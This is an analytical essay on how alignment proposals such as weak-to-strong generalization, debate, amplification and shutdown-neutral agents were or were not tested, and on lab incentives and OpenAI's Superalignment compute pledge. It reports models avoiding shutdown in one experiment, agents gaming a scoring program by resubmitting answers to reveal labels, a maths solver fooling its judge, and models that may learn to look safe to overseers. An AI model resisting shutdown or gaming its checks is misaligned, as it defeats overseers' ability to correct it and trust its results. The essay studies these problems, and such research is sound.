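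The reply is that a proof can be logically sound without being relevant to real systems. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which implies that agents in some unfamiliar situations will probably avoid shutdown. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, because it has never encountered one before. Modern networks usually generalise better than that, so we may learn little about them from the theorem, even though it is correct.

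Experiments in Minecraft revealed a similar problem with assistance games. The first off-switch theorem assumes that the person is rational, but the assistants trained with nearly rational simulated people were the worst at helping. Mathematics alone could not have shown how much this assumption matters in practice.

Experiments can be irrelevant too. In one that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. But the resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind researchers strengthened the instruction to allow shutdown and told three leading models exactly how to comply. Some of the apparent drive to survive may have been confusion about the instructions.

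Theorists can therefore keep their proofs while others test whether the assumptions fit real systems. For logical induction, researchers could ask language models for the probabilities of thousands of mathematical claims, then see whether simple programs could profit by trading at those probabilities. If the programs profited, the theorem would still be true, but there would be less reason to think its conclusions apply to the systems people are building.

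## Weak-to-strong generalization: a proposal built around an available experiment

Work on shutdown and logical induction began with a definition of an ideal agent. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested beginning with the language models researchers already had. GPT-3's training data included far more about illness than most people who give health advice on Reddit have read. But when someone described their symptoms, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 to find ways to get its best advice. They could then "practice the thing we eventually want to be good at", which is supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisors.

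Until about 2019, researchers had no access to models that could outperform people at tasks like this. By then they had settled on most of their agendas, which relied on pen-and-paper arguments or small simulated worlds.

### Novices, models and experts

This was the idea behind sandwiching a model between novices and experts. In one of Cotra's examples, expert programmers first train a model to write short programs, which shows how well it can do. People who can't program then try to train it to the same standard without the programmers' help. The same design would work for translation, with novices who know one language and have a dictionary for the other.

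Cotra answered the worry that such research was just product development by pointing out that sandwiching makes the job harder than a business would want, since a company that wanted a good programming model would simply hire programmers.

One reader of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* objected that the problem is centuries old. A business owner who knows no law needs a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't fully understand the business, and the reader said nobody has found a reliable way to get one. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might need new ideas, but thought that trying it would help researchers find them.

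In the first trial, by Bowman and colleagues, people working with the chatbot answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, well below the 90% estimated for experts. Participants learned to cross-examine the chatbot, for instance by asking about each possible answer in a new conversation.

The participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions, their combined vote was wrong 19% of the time even when it was at the scale's maximum confidence. This is a serious weakness because the aim is to find methods that people can trust when no expert is available to catch mistakes. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which the overseers of a superhuman system could not.

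### A small model in the overseer's place

Trials like this need paid participants and many hours of conversation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had formed that July to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Their experiment has three steps:

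1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. Measure its accuracy, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

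$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the share of the gap recovered is $(75-60)/(90-60) = 0.5$. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student model could outperform its only teacher because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task in its earlier training. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 essay with the same title as the OpenAI paper, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who knows the language will learn the intended lesson, because the typos don't fit any pattern the student would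 consider.

### Good on quizzes, poor on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
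|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student's confidence (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in ability | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings (10–20 points more) |

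The confidence method adds a reward for confident predictions by the student. Suppose the supervisor labels a film review negative, but the student gives a 90% probability that it is positive. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "negative", while the extra reward pushes it towards "positive". This works when the student is usually right in such disagreements. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) warns that the student can be confidently wrong about examples in the supervisor's blind spots. Rewarding confidence there would reinforce the mistake.

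The poor result on ChatGPT replies matters most for alignment, because RLHF uses reward models to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervisors could eventually train superhuman reward models, which developers would then use to align other systems. They concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on this task often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data, because it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about five points. But finding that peak requires the correct answers, as it did in DeepMind's experiment with debate training.

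### Why others took it up

Anyone with two models of different ability and a set of questions with known answers can run this experiment. It needs no human participants, so results come quickly, and researchers can tell from a single number whether a new method is better than the last one.

OpenAI announced the paper in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), along with open-source code and $10 million in grants. According to *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and weak-to-strong generalization was the first topic listed.

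Small models are enough for a first test. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and students with 7 and 14 billion. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites versions of the experiment for image models and step-by-step reasoning, and one in which a debate helps the weak supervisor. Researchers were still proposing new methods in July 2026, for example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

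Comparatively few people specialize in the topic. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people worked on it full time, so many of the papers probably came from machine-learning researchers who spend most of their time on other subjects.

### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may be too easy. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If people label its training examples, it may learn to reproduce their judgements, mistakes included, like the human simulator in ELK. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a GPT-2-level model. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, but this may not hold when the supervisors are human.

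The second concerns what the student has already seen. People can do most of the test tasks, and GPT-4's training text probably contained similar questions with good answers. For the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples was often nearly as effective as fine-tuning. A superhuman system may know things that nobody has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues partly checked this second worry with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from unlabeled images, and that model still did much better than AlexNet. They also suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, since a child's mistakes may differ in kind from a small model's.

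Later theory suggests other limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. But it also finds that a poor teacher limits the student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that current techniques fall well short of the best possible result.

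The 2025 essay extends the objection about training text. If weak labels work by steering a model towards the closest thing it has already read, the model should perform at best about as well as the best human in that text. The essayist concedes that models might go somewhat beyond this, because networks sometimes answer questions nobody has asked before, but also argues that the student will eventually learn to mimic its teacher as the gap between them grows. This will happen sooner, on the essayist's account, if the student's training text includes much of the teacher's writing. One of the original paper's authors told the essayist that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

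### Nine agents and a score to raise

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the problem. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a shared forum and a program that scored their results. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only a tenth of the gap.

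Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One method recovered 93% using contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns had developed before joining OpenAI. It used a probe to look for truth in the student's activations, and gave more weight in training to examples where the probe's output matched the weak supervisor's label. Another method recovered 75% by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student itself grouped the texts.

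The comparison with people favours the agents, which put in far more hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit results to the scoring program as often as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test questions. Some agents exploited this by changing one answer and resubmitting to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the team disqualified the entries it caught.

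As a better test of the methods, the researchers applied the two they had selected to new tasks in mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved there. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor at programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

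Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% of the original gap with small models and tried it on a much larger one, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's initial judgments, and they tried only one method. The agents succeeded with small models, but there is little evidence yet that their success carries over to the models people use.

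Anthropic chose weak-to-strong generalization because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. In August 2026, Anthropic reported using similar agents on other alignment failures, such as deception.

### When nobody can measure the ceiling

Debate and ELK began with arguments about superhuman AI, and researchers then had to look for experiments to test them. Weak-to-strong generalization started instead from an experiment that researchers could run immediately. Its safety argument is still incomplete and depends on the assumption that a superhuman model trained on flawed human labels will learn what people meant rather than what they would say.

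The share of the gap recovered cannot settle this, because calculating it requires correct answers. On a task that people cannot judge, nobody can measure the ceiling or the student's accuracy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers would instead have to predict how a model trained on easier tasks will behave on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues likewise thought that good scores alone would not justify enough trust, and that researchers also need to understand when and why the method works.

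A high average can also hide serious errors. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 87%, the student has recovered 90% of the gap. The missing three points might be harmless errors scattered across the questions, or they might be cases where a dangerous program looked safe to the supervisor.

OpenAI's plan assumed that people could align a superhuman AI researcher without first answering hard philosophical questions about human values. A commenter on *OpenAI Superalignment weak to strong generalization* replied that the AI would probably have to answer them itself, and doubted that anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

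Experiments could still come closer to the real problem. Researchers could train a large student model on a lot of the weak supervisor's writing, so that the supervisor is easy to imitate, and remove text that shows how to do the task well from the training data. If the student still recovered most of the gap, we would have more reason to expect human labels to work on a model that has learned from human writing.

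## What made a test possible: tractability and compute compared across the cases

Researchers took up weak-to-strong generalization quickly because they could run its experiment with models and questions they already had. The table compares it with the other cases, including three rows for the work on idealised agents. It omits quantilizers because developers use a similar method, best-of-$n$ sampling, simply to get better answers, so it is hard to say what stage the proposal has reached. The "Stated" column gives the year of the first full paper, though some of the ideas are older.

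| Proposal | Stated | First toy test | First language-model test | Furthest stage | Was the critical assumption tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | Deployed | Only on work the judges understood |
| Debate | 2018 | 2018 | 2023 | Language models | Partly, in short debates |
| Amplification | 2018 | 2018 | 2021 | Language models | In separate parts |
| ELK | 2021 | None | 2022 | Language models | Only where researchers knew the answers |
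| Impact measures | 2017 | 2018 | 2026, in modified form | Toy setting (modified form: language models) | Only in small games |
| Assistance games | 2016 | 2016 | 2026 | Language models | Only the model of human behaviour |
| Agents neutral about shutdown | By 2024 | 2024 | 2026 | Language models | Not with a real shutdown |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None | None | Formalised | No |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2023 | Not needed | 2023 | Language models | No, a small model replaced the human overseer |

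Researchers ran some kind of experiment on most of these proposals within about a year of the first paper. The long delays came in moving from a toy setting to language models, which took two years for RLHF, three for amplification, five for debate, eight for impact measures and ten for assistance games. The last column of the table varies much less, because nobody has fully tested the critical assumption of any of these proposals.

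### What the productive tests shared

The experiments that led to further experiments had most of these features:

1. A usable stand-in: an available person or model could play the superhuman system or its overseer.
2. Known answers: the experimenters could score the result even when the overseer could not.
3. A baseline: there was an obvious simpler method to beat.
4. Informative partial results: researchers could learn something from a run that half worked.
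5. A fit with existing training methods: the proposal needed new labels or a new reward, and the rest of the training could stay the same.

Even the first three take work to arrange. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in one of their programming tests with a model as large as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The new judge could do well without a critic. A stand-in therefore has to be weaker than the system it oversees by the right amount, and that amount changes whenever better models come out.

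Suitable benchmarks were also scarce. Elasky and colleagues found that most were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. On one coding benchmark, the debates exposed mismatches between the problem descriptions and the tests meant to check the solutions. Debate might have beaten consultancy just by using more compute, so the researchers added a second consultant, but this did not close the gap.

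### Three comparisons

Debate and amplification are the most similar of the cases. Both were proposed in 2018 papers that Christiano and Amodei worked on, and both began with a toy experiment. But a debate can be as short as one answer and one critique and still end in a verdict that researchers can mark right or wrong. Results from a small amplification tree are much harder to interpret, since Ought's experiments might have failed only because the trees were too small.

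Better models also affected the two proposals differently. Once a model could read a whole novel, researchers no longer needed to split it up, so amplification lost its best test on real text. Debate researchers could switch to harder questions. But debates this short do not test the long exchanges in the 2018 theorem.

In both RLHF and assistance games, a machine has to learn what someone wants, but RLHF needs only people's comparisons and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF's early failures were also easier to learn from. The Pong agent that never tried to win had learned half the game, while the Minecraft assistant trained with a standard algorithm learned to do almost nothing. But RLHF also had an obvious commercial use, so this comparison cannot isolate the technical causes.

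ELK and weak-to-strong generalization both address the risk that models learn their labellers' mistakes, and Collin Burns worked on both. They differed mainly in what counted as success. ARC wanted a strategy that worked in the worst case, while Burns and his OpenAI colleagues measured average performance, so recovering 40% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models instead of 20% counted as progress. The OpenAI team used a small model as the overseer and could count its mistakes.

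Impact measures are an exception. By 2020 they had all five features: a small agent to stand in for a powerful one, a count of the damage, an unpenalised agent for comparison, scores that could improve gradually, and a penalty that researchers could add to an ordinary reward. Work on them still nearly stopped. The five features made experiments possible, but researchers also had to believe the results would matter.

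Barnes's debates between people involved no machine learning, yet they uncovered obfuscated arguments, still the most serious known problem with debate. An experiment that fits existing training methods is easier to repeat and extend, but an experiment can be very informative without that fit.

### Was compute the obstacle?

Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Impact measures stalled even though a full run took only eight hours on one graphics processor, while RLHF reached the public although its later experiments required GPT-3.

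Compute affected who could run which experiments. Elasky and colleagues worked outside the leading labs, using open-weight models, which anyone can download, and paid access to Claude and Gemini. They had a grant and donated credits, and they built on debate software that Samuel Arnesen had written for earlier experiments. But they tested only how well a judge labelled answers, and training a model on those labels takes more compute. Guan and Hou's small models gained almost nothing from debate training, and the more successful attempt came from Google DeepMind.

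Some questions need a frontier model, one of the most capable available. One of the automated researchers' methods for weak-to-strong generalization did well on small models but made no detectable difference when tried on Claude Sonnet 4. Only a group that could train a model of that size could have found this.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says that work depending on frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for outsiders, but that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful inquiry. In February 2026, OpenAI gave \$7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund typically gives a project £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with access to compute. Even a £50,000 grant would cover the roughly \$18,000 cost of the nine-agent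 experiment on weak-to-strong generalization.

Testing debate depended more on having a suitable model than on having a lot of compute. In 2018 no amount of compute would have let researchers run a useful debate between language models, but by 2026 a small group could rent access to several models that could debate well.

### The 20% pledge

Giving an alignment team far more compute would be one way to find out how much compute matters. OpenAI promised to do this when it formed its Superalignment team, pledging 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

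The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink relative to the company's total as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI used the pledged compute evenly over the years, each year's share would be 5% of the 2023 total. If the company's total also doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three.

The team seems to have received much less computing power than it expected. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to the promised 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the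 rest in the fourth year.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. In 2026, Tech Brew reported that *The New Yorker* had found the team received only around 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That would fit a plan to increase the team's share later, but the team was gone before the larger share would have arrived.

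OpenAI maintains that it kept its promise. In a 2024 letter, U.S. senators asked what the company was doing to meet the pledge or, if it was not meeting it, what share of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, as NDTV reported, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement could be read that way. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute "to this effort" immediately after introducing the new team, but also said that it expected many teams to contribute.

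One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published its paper on weak-to-strong generalization, so the shortage may have limited larger follow-up experiments more than the first ones. But the team also lost three of that paper's co-authors, Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the year's departures from OpenAI. We can't tell how much more the team would have done with the promised compute, or whether its unpublished ideas would have tested the critical assumption.

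### Eleven proposals from 2020

Someone who picks cases after seeing how they turned out can easily find a pattern that fits. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* provides a partial check, because Hubinger published it in May 2020, before most of the language-model tests in the first table. Hubinger assessed whether each proposal would produce an aligned system, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the result would be useful enough to compete, but not whether the proposal would be easy to test.

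Each entry combines a way of building a system with a way of checking it for deception or other dangerous behaviour. Several use transparency tools, which let people inspect a network's internal workings. The right-hand column lists the closest prominent work, though lesser-known experiments may exist.

| Proposal | Main idea | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Reward honesty and cooperation in a simulated world, then inspect the agent | Teams audited a model with a planted objective, without the simulated world |
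| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A person and the current model inspect each new model | Researchers tested amplification on puzzles, without the inspections |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Make the inspection part of training | The same puzzles, without the safety training |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Train the model to win the assisted person's approval | The book-summary experiment came close, without the safety training |
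| Microscope AI | Train a predictor, study what it has learned, and leave decisions to people | Google DeepMind researchers taught grandmasters chess concepts taken from AlphaZero |
| STEM AI | Train only on science and mathematics, so the model learns little about people | Developers built narrow scientific models, but as research tools |
| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | Learn a reward for one domain and halt outside it | Reward modelling became part of RLHF, which developers use for general chatbots |
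| Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Have AI assistants help people judge the next system | OpenAI tested models that write critiques, without the safety training |
| Debate with transparency tools | Let debaters inspect each other's internal workings | Researchers tested debate repeatedly, without the inspections |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective and relaxed adversarial training | Also reward the model when the person it assists does well at a task | No prominent test |
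| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training | Train one model to explain another to people, then discard the other | No prominent test |

No prominent experiment has tested any of the eleven proposals as a whole. Researchers tested the parts that fit existing training methods, such as reward models, critiques and debates, and mostly left out the safety checks meant to accompany them.

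Hubinger anticipated one obstacle to testing when discussing debate. A debater needs examples of deception to learn to catch it, so someone would have to build the deceptive models that the method is meant to prevent. Researchers later made models to stand in for these. OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods could detect them, and Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise did much the same with a model that had a planted objective.

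Relaxed adversarial training appears in five of the eleven proposals. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to handle them properly. The relaxed version does not require anyone to find an actual input. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down. Combined with imitative amplification, the training loss is roughly

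$$L(M) = D\left(M, \mathrm{Amp}(M)\right) + \lambda\, \hat{P}(\text{catastrophe}).$$

$D$ measures how far the model's answers are from the assisted person's, $\hat{P}$ is that person's estimate of the danger, and $\lambda$ sets the estimate's weight. Checking throughout training may stop deception from developing, whereas a later inspection would have to find deception the model was already hiding. But the model may learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe. To test for this, researchers would need a model with a danger that they knew about but the overseer did not.

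The best-known descendant, latent adversarial training, does not need a capable overseer. An algorithm alters the numbers inside a network to make it perform badly, and training teaches the network to perform well anyway. Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this on image and language models in 2024. The method fits ordinary training and is easy to score. But researchers have to specify good or bad behaviour in advance, whereas Hubinger's overseer was supposed to recognise dangers that nobody had listed.

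What happened to the eleven proposals therefore fits the pattern, but they are not independent pieces of evidence, because six are forms of amplification, counting recursive reward modelling. Hubinger also included only methods that build advanced AI through machine learning, which excludes work like logical induction.

The five features came from looking back at experiments with known outcomes. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and the first table has only nine rows, so a different set of features might fit it just as well. Companies also don't have to publish their failures, so a proposal that a lab tried and quietly dropped would look untested to outsiders.

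## Lab incentives, fashion and funding

Companies can keep their failures private, but their published papers show which safety research they were willing to finish and release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Far more dealt with human feedback than with any other subject.

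### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause accidents or enable misuse on a large scale, and put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

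| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a network's internals into concepts people understand) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
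| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The largest category, at 39%, covers RLHF and Constitutional AI as well as debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization, so its share doesn't show how much effort went into supervising superhuman systems.

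The count also leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may hold back results that would help competitors or attackers, or may not bother to write a paper. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic reports publishing less than before because some of the work is routine, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes the models more valuable commercially, so colleagues might object to sharing it. If other labs are similar, their research may favour commercially useful methods even more than the published papers suggest.

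The figures are more than two years old. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers the whole field and uses different categories, so comparing it with these figures would not show whether the labs' priorities have changed.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered three reasons a company might do each kind of research: to improve its reputation, comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. RLHF helped with all three, because it made chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. Debate and amplification were still too immature to improve deployed systems, so they brought less reputational benefit. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were nearly ready to use, because the benefits would come sooner and more reliably.

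Commercial usefulness also helps explain why labs did little with assistance games, which Delaney and colleagues classify under power-seeking. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently. Methods for preventing power-seeking may restrain these tendencies and so reduce the system's economic value. Impact measures have the same drawback.

The incentives explain interpretability less well. Most customers never see this research and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason. They left values out of their analysis, although concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies.

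Concern for reputation can also discourage publication. A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that the safety team could publish more only after months of internal lobbying. The commenter blames middle managers rather than the company's leaders.

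In 2024, Delaney and colleagues named three areas that labs were unlikely to take up without outside support: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. The forecast already looks doubtful for model organisms, since Anthropic built one for its 2025 auditing exercise. Labs need such models to test their own safety checks, which may be a stronger incentive than Delaney and colleagues allowed for.

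### Did the engineering leave the theory behind?

Richard Ngo thinks that incentives changed the purpose of the research as well as the choice of topics. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling each came with an argument about how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo argues that from the start these theoretical arguments were separate from the engineering their proposers went on to do, which was mostly RLHF.

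Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but OpenAI's papers added RLHF because it improved performance. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far. He also says that the next step after RLHF more or less never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

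Part of Ngo's explanation is psychological. People join a lab for its pay and prestige, then drift towards work their colleagues approve of, and they can usually find an argument that this work helps safety. Ngo remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A commenter from another OpenAI team recalls saying at the time that this was a poor reason. Ngo also admits to once voting down a post on relations with AI companies, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

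OpenAI trained models to summarize books and write critiques, and ran a weak-to-strong experiment, while Google DeepMind trained models to debate, so the claim that the next step never came is too strong. But these projects used the parts of the proposals that fitted existing training methods, as one would expect from Ngo's account.

Marks, who had defended RLHF as a necessary baseline for debate, also argued that commercial benefits are not a sign that alignment research has failed. Many obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so solving the deeper problem would probably improve the products too. Practical applications also help show which ideas are real, while researchers who rely on argument alone may fall for intellectual fads.

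Marks agreed that researchers should change a strategy that has made things worse, but wanted Ngo to count the benefits as well as the harms. Current models mostly refrain from causing havoc, write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and can help with safety research. Ngo replied that the field had mostly been lucky in these respects, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened if researchers had chosen differently. Ngo accepts that this uncertainty also makes it hard to show that their choices did net harm, and bases the argument on how researchers justified those choices.

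Motives are hard to test, however. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, which is surprising if prestige drives people's choices. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at a lab diminish after a few years. But if both staying and leaving fit the explanation, neither is much evidence for it. Honest disagreement could also explain some of these choices. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research, for instance, will see less harm in making those systems more capable.

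The reply that most affected Ngo concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, who had praised OpenAI's follow-up paper on learning to summarise. Yudkowsky praised it because its researchers realised that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and measured how much, by testing what happens when a model optimises too hard for a learned reward. Ngo called this surprising, and moved a little towards seeing the work on RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. The engineers were therefore testing at least one of the theorists' worries.

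### Why labs do little theory

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the labs do hardly any theory because they have learned that experiments work. Machine learning has advanced through experiments for decades, and researchers at the labs keep seeing new successes, which makes it hard for them to try anything else.

Irving doubts that experiments will be as reliable once AI systems surpass people, and gives an example from Go. If a program trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength, it learns bad habits that happen to work against that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. DeepMind's maths solver went wrong in a similar way when it learned to fool its judge. Researchers can miss such effects unless they design small experiments to imitate superintelligence. Irving thinks the labs could still be right, and wants people to pursue both approaches.

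Irving has a stake in this argument, since Resolution, where he runs research, was set up partly to do the theoretical work that labs neglect. But OpenAI described a similar division of labour when it announced its grant to The Alignment Project. It said that independent teams should explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that such work would matter if today's dominant methods stop scaling.

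If labs neglect theory out of habit, an impressive theoretical result might persuade them to do more of it. If they neglect it because their incentives favour work that is useful sooner, they would go on leaving it to others until it improved a product. OpenAI's willingness to fund theory elsewhere suggests that incentives are the reason, because the company sees some value in the work but doesn't make it a priority for its own staff.

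Some researchers interested in theory have also left the labs, which probably leaves fewer people there to argue for it. Besides Christiano and Hilton, Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that works on formal foundations for safety.

### Fashion, or a good reason to switch?

Alignment researchers may have moved to language models because others were doing so, or because the models made new experiments possible. Researchers who were following others would tend to switch soon after a prominent success, whether or not their own proposal needed language models, and might struggle to explain what the new models let them do. Those who switched to run a particular experiment would do so once models could support it.

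The dates of the first language-model tests fit the second description better. The tests are spread from 2019 to 2026, and only two are from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. If researchers had simply been following ChatGPT, there should have been more that year. But the dates of first tests reflect only what the pioneers did, and fashion may have more influence on how many people follow them.

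Researchers also cite new opportunities among their reasons. In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. That was three years before ChatGPT, so he was hardly following a trend. Anthropic's first paper argued that researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to study, and that language models had removed this excuse. *What just happened?*, which quotes both statements, points out that Anthropic was itself creating the assistant it proposed to align. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, since someone following a trend could give the same ones.

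In DeepMind's move to language models, imitation and good reasons are hard to separate. In 2018 and 2019 its most senior researchers thought that general intelligence would probably need a body, or at least a virtual world to act in, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to a history by Sebastian Mallaby that Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving argued that language already contains much of what people have learned from the physical world. He also knew, but could not say, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, so the colleagues who followed his lead were following someone who knew more than they did. DeepMind started work on its first large language model in 2020.

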